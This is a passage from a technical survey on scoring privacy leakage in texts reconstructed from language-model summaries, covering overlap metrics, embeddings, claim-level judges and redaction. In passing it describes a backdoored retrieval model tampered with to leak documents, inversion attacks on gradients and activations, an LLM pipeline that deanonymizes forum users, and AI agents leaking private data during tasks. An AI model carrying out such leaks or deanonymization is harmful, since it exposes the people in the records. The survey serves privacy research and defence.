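The results in *RAGLeak* (2026) show that the same ROUGE-L threshold can be strict for emails and lax for code. The paper studies systems that look up documents and pass them to a language model, and an attack in which somebody has tampered with the model so that it leaks the documents. Like earlier work, it counts an extraction as successful if ROUGE-L exceeds 0.5. Its results include rows labelled "benign", apparently for models that nobody had tampered with. On medical questions and company emails, these models scored between 0.07 and 0.22 and almost never passed the threshold. On computer code, they scored 0.41 to 0.46 and passed in 40% to 44% of cases, because an answer to a programming question naturally repeats much of the code it is about. The threshold would also be lax for hospital notes, since the note about John Reed passes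 at 0.52, although B fails.

Studies of trained attackers often include a fourth comparison, with a model not trained for the task. This measures how much the training contributes, not how much the summary does. Zhang and colleagues use this comparison when they score reasoning reconstructed from summaries. They also caution that overlap scores may miss improvements in coherence and in the correctness of individual steps.

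### Settings that move the score

Two researchers can score the same reconstruction with the same measure and get different numbers, for example because they split the text into words differently. If the software splits only at spaces, punctuation stays attached to the words, so "lopez," with its comma doesn't match "lopez". B also loses "lithium" and "chest" this way, and its ROUGE-1 score drops from 0.34 to 0.14. A's score stays at 0.71 because none of its matching words is next to a punctuation mark.

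Removing common function words has the opposite effect. Zmandar and colleagues do this before they compute ROUGE. In the hospital note, it would delete "was", "on", "with", "after" and "her", lowering A's score to 0.56 and raising B's to 0.42. This is probably better for privacy, since the remaining words carry more of the content, but the scores can't be compared with those computed with function words included.

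Placeholders are a more serious problem because they can inflate scores. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) reports that replacing every rare word in both the translation and the reference with the same marker raised one English–Finnish system's BLEU score from 22.2 to 25.4, although the translations were no better. Medical records used in research often have such markers in place of names. If a hospital replaced the name, age, day and drug with labels like [NAME] and [DRUG] in both the source and A, the two would become identical and A would score a perfect 1.

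*Smoothing* replaces zero counts with small positive values, which matters whenever a text is short. Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to pool its counts over a whole test set, where, as Post notes, zero counts are rare. Privacy researchers often score each sentence separately, and then a sentence scores zero if it has no matches at even one n-gram length. One smoothing method adds 1 to the matches and the totals for pairs and longer runs, which raises B's score from 0 to 0.11. Another counts the first length without matches as half a match, the next as a quarter and the next as an eighth, which gives B a score of 0.04.

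Length affects the measures differently. The fragment "chest pain after stopping her" is copied word for word from the source, so all four BLEU precisions are perfect, but it is only five words long, and the brevity penalty reduces its BLEU score to 0.17. Its ROUGE-1 score is 0.53. Recall has the opposite weakness to precision, because adding words can never lower it. An adversary who appends a list of every common surname and every psychiatric drug will include "Lopez" and "lithium", and each match raises recall.

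When the source is long, length can affect these scores more than anything else. An 80-word summary of a 600-word document has a ROUGE-1 of at most 0.24, even if every word matches, and its BLEU score can't exceed 0.002. A model that expands the summary to 600 words of plausible prose will easily score higher on both, partly by using words like "the", "of" and "patient" about as often as the source does. A text of the right length on the same topic is therefore a fairer baseline than the unchanged summary, which is too easy to beat.

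Researchers can also inflate a score by choosing the best of many samples. If an adversary generates seven versions of A, one for each day of the week, the version with the correct day, Tuesday, has a ROUGE-1 of 0.79 instead of 0.71. But the adversary has learned nothing, because only the researcher, who has the source, can tell which day is correct. Reporting the best score is legitimate if the adversary can choose without seeing the source, for instance by checking the candidates against a public record. Otherwise, the average over all samples is the right score to report.

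### Comparing papers

Post found that changing only how the software split the translation and the reference into words moved one system's BLEU score by about 1.0 point out of 100 on average, and by up to 1.8. Adding a second human translation as a reference raised the English–Finnish system's score from 22.04 to 25.25, because a phrase can match either one. A private source normally has only one version, which removes this complication. Post couldn't determine exactly how scores were computed in four of seven influential translation papers, including the one that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

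Post's remedy was SacreBLEU, a program that prepares the reference text automatically and prints a line recording every setting, but the problem continued. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021) reviewed 769 papers and found that nearly 40% of those from 2019 and 2020 compared their results with scores copied from other papers, often without confirming that the scores were comparable. It also shows that standardising punctuation and splitting words aggressively can raise BLEU by several points.

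Machine translation has shared test sets, but papers on reconstruction use different source texts and give the adversary different side information. Their scores would not be comparable even with identical software settings. The numbers below come from attacks that don't use summaries, and give only a sense of scale.

In *FEDSPY-LLM*, Meerza, Wang and Liu (2026) reconstruct training text from the updates exchanged in federated learning, in which hospitals or companies train a shared model and exchange only the numerical updates, called gradients, that each one computes from its own data. When an update came from a single clinical note, the reconstruction had a ROUGE-1 of 87 out of 100, a ROUGE-2 of 57 and a ROUGE-L of 73. With the same attack, kind of text and target model, ROUGE-1 fell to 51 when eight notes were mixed into one update, and to 11 with 128 notes.

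Their results for an older attack, TAG, show why one score is seldom enough. On short English sentences, TAG reached a ROUGE-1 of 78 but a ROUGE-2 of only 10, so it recovered most of the words but hardly any of their order. Meerza and colleagues also report how many names and clinical terms each attack recovered, because general word overlap can miss them.

Dai and colleagues attack a different arrangement, in which a model is split by layers across several computers that pass intermediate values, called activations, along a chain. One dishonest participant trains a model to turn the activations back into text. ROUGE-1 ranged from 0.80 to 0.98 across three target models and four collections of text. On invented personal records, BLEU-1, which counts single words, was 0.67 to 0.77, and BLEU-4 was 0.47 to 0.59. With GPT-2 XL as the target, ROUGE-1 on those records was 0.84, and the attack recovered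 62% of the email addresses exactly. The email figure is much easier to interpret, because a whole email address is very hard to guess by chance.

Gradients and activations are long lists of numbers computed directly from the text, and they can hold far more of its wording than an 80-word summary can. A reconstruction from a summary is unlikely to score 0.9 unless the document is very short, the summary copies it, or the adversary's model has already seen it. In the last case, researchers also measure how much of the source the output reproduces in long verbatim runs, which are much harder to match by chance than single words.

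## Scoring recovery by meaning with embeddings, claims and facts

Reconstruction B scored badly on shared words because it gave the surname and the drug in its own wording. To credit such a text, researchers can use embeddings to compare its meaning with the source's, or they can split the source into separate facts and check whether the reconstruction contains each one. Comparing embeddings takes little computation and gives one number. Checking facts takes more work, usually done by a language model, but the result is much closer to what Maria Lopez would want to know.

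### Cosine similarity and BERTScore

The embedding of a text is a vector, usually of several hundred to several thousand numbers. The usual way to compare two of them, $u$ and $v$, is *cosine similarity*:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|} = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

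A single vector per text can't show which parts matched. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, instead gave every token its own vector, which also depends on the words around it. For source tokens $x_i$ and reconstruction tokens $y_j$, with all vectors scaled to length 1, the score pairs each token with its most similar counterpart in the other text:

$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_i \max_j\, x_i \cdot y_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_j \max_i\, x_i \cdot y_j, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

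BERTScore was designed to handle paraphrases. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore can match "imported" with "foreign", and in the hospital note it can match B's "quit" with "stopping".

The same tolerance also raises A's score. "Gomez" is a surname like "Lopez", so the two words probably have similar vectors and A gets partial credit for the wrong name, as it does for "Thursday" and "insulin". ROUGE gives no credit for those words. An optional setting weights each token by $-\log$ of the share of reference texts that contain it, so a word found in every admission note counts for almost nothing and "lithium" counts for a lot. This removes credit for filler, but it also gives more weight to A's partial credit for "insulin".

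### Why texts on one topic score high

Developers train embedding models to place similar texts close together, mostly for search and sorting, where the topic matters more than any single detail. Changing one word may reverse a text's meaning but barely move its vector.

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives the example of the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and a close paraphrase, which human raters scored 0.96 out of 1 for similarity. But eight of nine embedding models rated the headline closer to its negation than to the paraphrase, and the ninth rated them equal. Across a standard benchmark, even among the pairs that people considered closest in meaning, the models rated the negation closer than the paraphrase about 23% of the time.

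Length makes this worse, because one word is a smaller part of the text. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two versions of a long sentence about Fulbright grants that differ only in the words "very well". Their similarity is 0.96, and it rises to 0.98 when one of them is negated. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes high similarity even between the short sentences "I go to school" and "I do not go to school". A reconstruction stating that Lopez had *not* stopped her lithium could therefore score nearly as high as one correctly stating that she had.

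In the tests of *Sentence Smith* (2025), replacing a specific term with a broader one caused about 9% of the embedding models' mistakes, while changing polarity caused about 29%. Summarisers often replace specific terms with broader ones, as when "lithium" becomes "a psychiatric drug", so embeddings may register that loss of detail better than a reversal of meaning.

Numbers are a serious weakness of embedding models. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two answers that differed only in the figure, such as 20% or 5%. The models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers point out that notes recording blood pressures of 120/80 and 180/110 look nearly identical but describe very different risks.

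*Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested how well 24 embedding models compare physical quantities. Two widely used models rated 2.5 metres as closer to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres, apparently because 2.5 and 7.5 both end in ".5". In tests of which of two quantities was nearer to a third, the models were right 68% of the time on average, and the best was right 75% of the time. Models generally considered stronger were not clearly better. The models also performed poorly at matching digits to number words, so a reconstruction with the wrong age in digits could outscore one with the right age spelled out.

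There is less direct evidence about names, but I would expect the same of two common surnames in otherwise identical notes.

The same raw similarity score can also mean different things under different models. Cao compared models' scores for sentence pairs that people had rated as unrelated or as sharing only a topic. Models of the E5 family scored these pairs between 0.6 and 1, and most other models scored them between 0.2 and 0.8. A score of 0.85 could therefore come from an unrelated pair under E5 but indicate a fairly close match under another model.

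Zhang, Kishore and colleagues deal with this by rescaling. They average the score over a million random pairs of web sentences to get a floor $b$, and report

$$\hat{R} = \frac{R - b}{1 - b}$$

However, this floor is too low for a privacy test because random web sentences share no topic. Suppose a reconstruction scores 0.92, random pairs average 0.84, and pairs of unrelated admission notes average 0.90. The rescaled score is 0.5 with the random floor and 0.2 with the admission-note floor. Most of the apparent recovery reflects the shared topic, which the adversary could have guessed.

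### Counting claims

An *atomic claim* is a statement that holds one indivisible piece of information. To score a reconstruction by claims, a grader splits the source into atomic claims and decides which of them the reconstruction supports. The hospital note yields five:

1. The patient's surname is Lopez.
2. She is 42.
3. She was admitted on Tuesday.
4. She had chest pain.
5. She had stopped taking lithium.

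A supports only the chest pain, while B supports the surname, the chest pain and the lithium. In the table, a text gets half credit for a vaguer version of the right fact.

| Text | Claims fully supported | Claims partly supported | Score out of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| The summary itself | 1 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Note about another patient | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Neighbour without the summary | 4 | 0 | 0.8 |
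| Neighbour with the summary | 4 | 1 | 0.9 |

B now ranks well above A, and A does no better than the note about John Reed. This is right because everything A says beyond the chest pain is false. The neighbour's two rows show why half credit matters, since a strict yes-or-no count would give 4 both before and after the neighbour reads the summary, even though the neighbour has learned that Lopez had stopped a psychiatric drug.

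The score still depends on how the grader splits the text. If the grader split claim 5 into two claims, that she had stopped a drug and that the drug was lithium, A's score would rise to two out of six. Every claim also has the same weight, so the chest pain counts as much as the lithium unless somebody marks in advance which claims are sensitive.

Counting how many of the source's claims the reconstruction recovers measures recall. To measure precision, the grader splits the reconstruction into claims and checks each one against the source. Only one of A's five corresponding claims is true, so an adversary who acted on A would mostly be acting on errors. All three of B's claims are true.

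### Entities, attributes and abstention

A narrower test compares only entities such as names, ages, dates and drugs. The grader lists them in both texts and computes $F_1$ from the matches, as ROUGE does with words. The hospital note has four: Maria Lopez, 42, Tuesday and lithium. A gets all four wrong and scores 0. B mentions two and scores 0.67 if the grader accepts "Ms Lopez" as a match for "Maria Lopez", or 0.33 if the grader requires the full name.

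Entity scores ignore how the facts are connected. "Maria Lopez, 42, started lithium on Tuesday" contains all four entities and scores 1, but it supports only two of the five claims. However, entity scores are better than exact match at ignoring filler. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, recovered ten-token texts from the internal vectors of GPT-2, an old open model. Their standard setting recovered 66.9% of the texts exactly, with an average character similarity of 0.918. The errors fell mostly on common function words, and the method recovered content words almost perfectly, so many of the texts counted as failures would still have revealed the private information.

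Sometimes the adversary wants just one attribute, such as which drug a patient took. The natural score is then the share of people for whom the guess is correct. This score should be compared with a baseline that always guesses the most common answer. If 60 of 100 patients who stopped a psychiatric drug had been taking lithium, always guessing "lithium" is right 60% of the time without reading any summaries. An attack that reaches 70% has gained ten percentage points from the summaries. Researchers should also report how many guesses they allowed, since it is easier to find the right answer in three guesses than in one.

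A real adversary doesn't have to answer every time. A blackmailer who can tell the good guesses from the bad needs only a few good ones. With abstention,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct answers}}{\text{answers given}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct answers}}{\text{all people who could be identified}}$$

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) show how this works in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, using 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had publicly linked their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts, the researchers had direct identifiers removed, and a second model searched the web for the person behind the summary. It named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and abstained on 86 (the counts leave one user unaccounted for). Precision was 226/251, or 90%, and recall was 226/338, or 67%. These users had not hidden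 their identities, so recall would probably be lower for people who had.

An adversary can usually raise precision by answering less often, so a single pair of precision and recall figures is hard to compare with another. Lermen and colleagues therefore fix the precision and report recall. In another test, they matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 forum accounts. At 90% precision, embedding similarity alone found 26% of the matching accounts, and adding a reasoning model raised that to 54%. At 99% precision, the figures were 4% and 45%. Embeddings could narrow the list of candidates but were poor at identifying which matches were reliable.

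### *A False Sense of Privacy*

In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) combined claim scoring with an adversary who already knows something about the person. They tested sanitised records, not summaries, but they too asked how much of the original someone can still learn from a version that is supposed to be safe. Their procedure has four steps.

1. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, splits each original record into atomic claims.
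2. The adversary receives three of these claims, chosen at random and reworded, as an acquaintance might remember them.
3. A search model looks up each known claim among the claims in the sanitised records. The record with the most matches becomes the adversary's guess at the person's record.
4. Llama rates how well that record supports each original claim: 1 for the same information, 2 for different but similar information and 3 for unsupported. It rates each claim five times, and the most frequent answer counts.

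The researchers rescale the ratings to a *semantic distance* from 0, where the record supports everything, to 1, where it supports nothing.

The researchers used two datasets. MedQA contains patient descriptions from US medical licensing exam questions, which read like case notes but aren't hospital records. WildChat contains real conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers summarised each WildChat conversation before splitting it, because facts from the chatbot's long replies would otherwise have outnumbered those about the user.

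| Treatment of the records | MedQA: right record found | MedQA: semantic distance | WildChat: semantic distance | MedQA: exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 69% |
| Azure PII removal | 79% | 0.26 | 0.26 | 67% |
| GPT-4o sanitises, then paraphrases | 70% | 0.33 | 0.38 | 67% |
| A model makes detected phrases vaguer | 55% | 0.55 | 0.29 | 62% |
| GPT-4o guesses attributes, then hides them | 54% | 0.53 | 0.46 | 62% |
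| Synthetic records | – | 0.52 | 0.83 | 61% |
| Synthetic records with differential privacy ($\varepsilon = 1024$) | – | 0.90 | 0.88 | 42% |

The best-known result, in the second row, is for Microsoft's commercial Azure tool, which detects personally identifiable information and replaces it with asterisks. Xin and colleagues conclude from the distance of 0.26 that 74% of the information could still be inferred. Counting only the surviving identifiers would not have revealed this. The tool scored 0.99 out of 1 for protection by that measure on MedQA, unsurprisingly, because the researchers had used the same tool to find the identifiers.

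If the rescaling gives half credit for a rating of 2, the 74% could mean that 74% of the claims survived intact, or that 48% did and the other 52% survived in a vaguer form. The attack recovered only 85% from unsanitised records, because it sometimes found the wrong record and the judge made mistakes, so the tool reduced what this adversary learned from 85% to 74%. The three known claims alone supported 20% of the information in MedQA and 35% in WildChat, which leaves roughly 54 and 39 percentage points that came from the sanitised records. That is still a great deal, and the paper describes its attack as a lower bound.

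The success rate also depends on which claims the adversary knows. In MedQA, the first claims are usually age, sex and main complaint, and the last ones are often laboratory results. After GPT-4o had guessed attributes such as age and hidden them, an adversary who knew the first three claims found the right record 39% of the time, compared with 64% for one who knew the last three, because the method hadn't been told to hide laboratory results.

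Xin and colleagues also repeated the test using ROUGE-L both to find the record and to score it. ROUGE-L mostly failed to find the right record from the reworded claims, so the untouched records got a distance (one minus ROUGE-L) of 0.71, almost as high as the Azure tool's 0.73. When the researchers instead found records with BM25, a search formula that gives rare words more weight, the Azure tool's ROUGE-L distance fell to 0.34 on MedQA and 0.26 on WildChat, close to or equal to the semantic distance. For the paraphrased MedQA records, the gap stayed large, with a ROUGE-L distance of 0.66 and a semantic distance of 0.33. Word overlap thus overstated protection in two ways, by failing to find the right record and by missing facts that were still there in different words.

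Synthetic records are new texts written by a model, here GPT-2, after training on the originals. Differential privacy adds a formal limit on how much any one original can affect them, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ means a stricter limit. Even at the very loose $\varepsilon = 1024$, the distance on MedQA rose from 0.52 to 0.90. But a model answering the exam questions was right 69% of the time with the original descriptions, 44% with no description and only 42% with these synthetic ones. Some of the protection comes from the text no longer making sense. For example, one sample generated at $\varepsilon = 3$ describes a man whose examination shows no abnormalities and then reports tenderness throughout his back. Xin and colleagues tested only one way of training with differential privacy, and they note that newer methods may do better.

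The same experiment shows how an embedding score can mislead. On the MedQA records made with $\varepsilon = 3$, the semantic distance was 0.92, so almost nothing had survived. An embedding-based distance was only 0.57, because the records were still about patients.

### Matching a reconstruction to its source

A reconstruction can be poor as text and still identify its source document. To test this, researchers search a whole collection using the reconstruction as the query and check whether the true source ranks first.

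Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*, found that a reconstruction can identify its source even when much of the wording is lost. They studied images of document pages, not summaries. Some search systems store each page as about 1,200 vectors, one per small patch of the image, and the researchers trained a model to redraw the page from these vectors. Text-recognition software recovered 47.4% of the original words from the redrawn pages and 45% of the numbers, capitalised words and acronyms. When the researchers used a redrawn page as a search query, the original ranked first among 19,252 pages 98.4% of the time.

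The baseline was the most similar page in the training data. It contained 23.4% of the original words, so a similar page alone could account for about half of the word recovery. It contained only 14.6% of the numbers, capitalised words and acronyms, which are harder to match by chance.

Word recovery and matching were only weakly correlated. Of the 44 redrawn pages that contained under 10% of the original words, three quarters still led to the right source. In another test, the researchers shuffled the stored vectors and had a model restore the order. Judged by words alone, shuffling would have seemed to work, because the redrawn pages contained 23.1% of the words, about the same as the baseline. But 93.5% of the pages matched their source.

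As with the attacks on gradients and activations, these rates don't carry over to an 80-word summary, though the separation between wording and identity probably does. Picking one document out of 19,252 takes about 14 bits of information, and the Lopez summary could easily provide that much if the hospital had only one such admission that week. Liu and colleagues add that this kind of matching tests the reconstruction and isn't itself an attack, because someone who already has the document doesn't need to rebuild it.

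An adversary might find the reliable parts of a reconstruction by generating several versions and keeping what they have in common. Two pages reconstructed from the same vectors with different random seeds agreed with each other about as much as each agreed with the source, so the words they shared were mostly genuine. I would trust this method less for summaries. A language model given "a psychiatric drug" may write "antidepressants" every time, simply because they are common.

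### Errors by model judges

Most claim-level scores depend on a language model's judgement, so the judge needs testing too. Three of Xin's team rated 580 claims without seeing any model's ratings. They agreed closely (Fleiss' kappa was 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The paper gives Llama's rank correlation with the human ratings as 0.95 in the text and 0.92 in a table, compared with 0.81 for ROUGE.

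High rank correlation shows that a judge puts claims in roughly the right order, but not that its average score is right. The averages changed when Xin and colleagues replaced Llama with GPT-4o. The share of MedQA information that survived the Azure tool rose from 74% to 82%, and the share that survived in synthetic records with $\varepsilon = 1024$ fell from 10% to 2%. The researchers attribute the higher leakage to GPT-4o's greater ability to draw inferences. Llama, the weaker judge, may also have made more random errors, which would pull both extremes towards the middle. The two runs used different known claims, so the change of judge may not explain the whole difference.

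Asking the judge five times removes some random errors but not consistent ones. A few of the differentially private records received very low privacy scores, and the researchers found on reading them that the judge had repeatedly reported leaks that weren't there. Errors in the search step can instead raise privacy scores. Many sanitised records received a perfect score only because the search had found the wrong record, and a better search might have exposed them.

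The middle rating is the most open to dispute, because judges could disagree about whether 47 is "different but similar" to 42 or wrong. A lenient judge could give A half credit for the age and half for stopping a drug, which would double its score to 0.4. In one of Xin and colleagues' examples, the attack linked a 56-year-old woman with a swollen knee joint to a synthetic record of a 42-year-old woman with the same complaint. They list "middle-aged woman" and "right knee problem" among the leaks. An adversary who believed the linked record would learn those facts but also accept the wrong age and laboratory values, and the score doesn't count those errors.

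A researcher can measure a judge's false alarms by having it rate the Lopez claims against the note about John Reed. Any claim it finds there, other than the chest pain, is an error. Using a judge that had no part in the attack also helps. Liu and colleagues did this because the search model that produced the stored vectors might detect its own features in the redrawn pages. An independent model still ranked the right source first 97.7% of the time.

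### Choosing a measure

| Privacy question | Measure | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Did the adversary reproduce the wording? | BLEU, ROUGE-2 or long exact runs | Another text of the same kind and length |
| Is the reconstruction about the same subject? | Cosine similarity or BERTScore | Unrelated texts on the same topic |
| How much of the content came through? | Share of source claims supported | Claims supported by what the adversary already knew |
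| Which identifying details came through? | Entity $F_1$, reported for each type | The same adversary without the summary |
| Can the adversary learn one particular fact? | Success at guessing the attribute | The most common answer, and guesses made without the summary |
| Can the adversary tell whose record it is? | Recall at a fixed precision, with abstention | Chance, given the number of candidates |

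The right row depends on the adversary. Lopez's neighbour already knows whose record it is, so a low matching rate would not protect Lopez, and the hospital should test whether the neighbour can guess the drug. Matching is the main risk when the adversary is a data broker who holds thousands of named records and buys a file of anonymous summaries.

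## Personal details that remain in summaries, and attempts to remove them

Sometimes the summary includes the private fact itself, so an adversary has nothing to reconstruct. If the hospital's summary had begun "Maria Lopez, 42", every recipient would know whose record it was. Hughes and colleagues tested how often language models make this mistake in medical and legal summaries.

The researchers filled hospital and asylum records with made-up personal details. Hospitals usually strip names from records before releasing them for research, so without this step the models would have had no names to leak. No model could have memorised the invented details in training, so a matching surname in a summary almost certainly came from the source rather than from side information.

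The study has three measures of leakage. The *private token ratio* is the share of a summary's tokens that are private. The *leaked documents ratio* is the share of summaries that contain at least one private detail. The *true positive rate*, in its usual sense, is the share of the source's private details that turn up in the summary. Here are three possible summaries of the Lopez note, counting words as tokens and treating the name, age and day as private:

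| Summary | Private token ratio | True positive rate | Counts as a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria Lopez, 42, was admitted with chest pain. | 3/8 = 38% | 3/4 = 75% | Yes |
| Lopez was admitted with chest pain after she stopped taking her prescribed medication. | 1/13 = 8% | 1/4 = 25% | Yes |
| A patient was admitted with chest pain after stopping lithium. | 0 | 0 | No |

The leaked documents ratio for this set is two out of three. It is the strictest of the measures and probably the most relevant to a patient, since one surname is enough to identify a record. The private token ratio is easier to misread because it falls whenever the summary gets longer, even if the surname stays in. All three measures depend on which details count as private, so the third summary gets a perfect score here even though the neighbour who saw the ambulance would learn from it that Lopez had been taking lithium.

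Hughes and colleagues tested two closed models and four open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. Their six prompting methods included telling the model to protect privacy, showing it examples, removing personal details before or after summarising, and asking it to reason step by step. They also tried fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. The models frequently left personal details in their summaries. The 74 private summaries that doctors wrote for comparison protected privacy significantly better.

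Doctors were able to summarise hospital records without naming the patients, which shows that summarising does not require such leaks. For legal text, Hughes, Ma and Aletras (2026) report in *Investigating Privacy Preservation of Language Models in Legal Text Summarization* that models often could not keep personal details out of summaries, though they call the study preliminary.

The main study first appeared in December 2024, and its conference version followed in November 2025, so the models it used are well behind those of late 2026. The most similar newer tests mostly use other tasks, such as writing emails for a user, but they cover some of the same defences.

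### Instructions to protect privacy

Telling the model to leave out private details takes almost no effort. Annamalai and colleagues examined short descriptions of medical chats written by several small or older models, in a system that has the model remove personal details as it summarises. Every model still left in some ages and genders. Gemma3-4B was the most reliable at removing ages and Claude Haiku 3 was the best at removing symptoms, so a hospital that tested a model only on names would not know how well it removed other details.

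The best figures for recent models come from Huang and colleagues, who tested AI assistants on hotel bookings and similar requests. They ran each assistant with an ordinary prompt and again with one that told it to protect privacy. The table gives the rate at which replies named an attribute outright and the rate, above the baseline, at which the guessing model's top three guesses included it. The inferred rate includes replies that named the attribute. "Task done" is the share of replies that met all the user's stated needs, such as dates and diet.

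| Assistant model | Named, ordinary → private prompt | Inferred, ordinary → private prompt | Task done, ordinary → private prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 10.3% → 0.0% | 40.8% → 25.2% | 95.1% → 94.8% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 5.1% → 0.9% | 26.1% → 16.2% | 90.9% → 90.2% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 3.7% → 0.0% | 19.4% → 16.3% | 92.0% → 91.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34.0% → 2.9% | 55.7% → 27.4% | 97.5% → 96.2% |
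| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 55.2% → 14.7% | 61.3% → 37.4% | 97.1% → 94.8% |

The instruction reduced outright naming of personal details by at least 73% for every model, with little effect on task performance. It reduced inference of those details by only 16% to 51%. Clues included requests for low-sodium food (high blood pressure), fully cooked meals and an aisle seat (pregnancy), and a room away from the lifts (insomnia).

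Many of these clues were unnecessary. Huang and colleagues counted leaks only on tasks that the assistant could complete without the sensitive records, and they point out that an assistant can ask whether a room has a fridge without mentioning medicine. A summariser can't leave out private details as freely, because the private facts in a medical record are often the ones the doctor needs.

A more elaborate instruction has the model think about privacy before it acts. According to the theory of *contextual integrity*, sharing information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting. For example, a doctor may tell a pharmacist about Lopez's lithium, but not her employer. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) had models reason about these norms before answering, on a benchmark that tests whether assistants reveal private information while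 carrying out a task. Leakage fell from 30.4% to 23.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 29.0% to 19.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, both models from 2025. Gemini's helpfulness score fell from 2.75 to 2.31, but Claude's rose from 2.49 to 2.69, although the paper says that the added caution makes models less helpful.

Newer models still leak private information on harder agent tasks. In *AgentCIScope* (2026), Claude Opus 5 leaked it in 32.5% of tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In OpenClaw, another agent program, Claude Opus 5 leaked it in 43.6% of tasks and GPT-6 Astra in 36.9%. All three combinations of model and program completed over 95% of the harmless tasks, so general incompetence doesn't explain the leaks. These rates don't apply to summarization, which is a much simpler task.

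When the researchers repeated each task in the same tests and counted a leak in any run, the rates rose to 46.0%, 58.0% and 48.1%. This result probably does carry over to a hospital that lets staff regenerate a summary until they like it, since each new draft is another chance for the model to include the patient's name. If the hospital keeps every draft, checking only the final version would miss some of the leaks.

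### Redaction before or after summarising

An instruction to omit personal details relies on the summarizing model to comply. Redaction removes them in a separate step, and the result depends on whether that step comes before or after summarization.

If the hospital redacts the record first, the summariser never receives the name "Maria Lopez" and can't repeat it. Details that the redaction misses may still drop out when the summariser shortens the text. But redaction can also remove information that the summariser needs. If the note also mentioned Lopez's sister, and both names became [NAME], it might be unclear which of them had stopped taking lithium.

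If the hospital summarises the record before redacting it, the summariser works from the full text, and the redaction step covers 80 words instead of 600. But the summariser may have reworded the private details. A tool that looks for ages in digits would catch "42" but could miss "in her early forties".

Redaction is most reliable for details with a fixed format. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) removed every planted string from summaries of groups of conversations by combining pattern-based redaction with a minimum group size. Surnames have no fixed format, and descriptions of illnesses vary even more. When Xin and colleagues tested Microsoft's redaction tool, most of the content remained recoverable even after the identifiers were removed.

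Researchers can easily misjudge how much redaction reduces a summary's usefulness. *A Case Study on the Impact of Anonymization Along the RAG Pipeline* (2026) had a model summarise both original and anonymised documents, and treated similarity between the two sets of summaries as a sign of usefulness. Similarity falls when redaction causes real errors, such as confusion between two sisters, but it also falls when a summary leaves out a name, which was the purpose of the redaction. A fairer test would check whether a doctor could make the same decisions from both summaries.

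### Race inferred from hospital summaries

Redaction and instructions both work best on facts stated explicitly in the text. *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, which is mainly about the internal vectors of a summarising model, also tests for a less explicit kind of leak: whether a classifier can work out a patient's race from summaries that almost never mention it.

The records came from a Boston hospital and dated from 2008 to 2019. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, generated the section describing the patient's stay from each discharge note. The researchers then trained two classifiers on summaries of 20,000 stays to predict the patient's race as listed in the hospital record. One was a language model pretrained on clinical text, and the other was a much simpler model that counted single words and pairs of words. The test set had 2,500 summaries, 500 from each of five groups (White, Black, Hispanic,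 Asian and other), so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

The researchers also counted how many summaries named a racial group, excluding phrases such as "black stool" and "white blood cell count". The last column of the table shows how well the medical problems, tests and treatments in the summary matched those in the hospital's own text, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Summaries | Name a racial group | Clinical classifier correct | Word-count classifier correct | Medical concepts matched ($F_1$) |
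|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.96% | 30.6% | 33.5% | 0.137 |
| Prompt asking for neutrality on race | 0.48% | 30.6% | 33.1% | 0.130 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.48% | 28.7% | 30.4% | 0.159 |
| Fine-tuning to hide race, mild | 0.56% | 29.9% | 31.0% | 0.163 |
| Fine-tuning to hide race, strong | 0.52% | 21.3% | 28.7% | 0.030 |
| Written by hospital staff | – | 29.8% | 32.8% | – |

Fewer than 1% of the summaries named a racial group, but both classifiers predicted race clearly better than chance. They did about as well on text that hospital staff wrote, so the model wasn't adding racial clues. The paper suggests that the clues lie in the medical content, such as other illnesses, medications, social history and patterns of care, but it doesn't establish which of these matter.

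An accuracy of 30% is weak evidence about any one patient. The test also used groups of equal size, whereas about 72% of patients in the full dataset were recorded as White. Always guessing "White" in the full dataset would be right far more often than either classifier was in the test. Equal groups remove this advantage, so the test measures only what the text reveals. The adversary would also need thousands of summaries from patients whose recorded race they already knew.

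The neutral prompt told the model to leave out cues about race, but 46% of the resulting summaries contained words like "race" or "racial identity", compared with 0.08% under the ordinary prompt. These words apparently came from statements that the summary was neutral. A simple search for racial terms would have counted these summaries as leaks, even though the classifiers did not predict race from them any more accurately.

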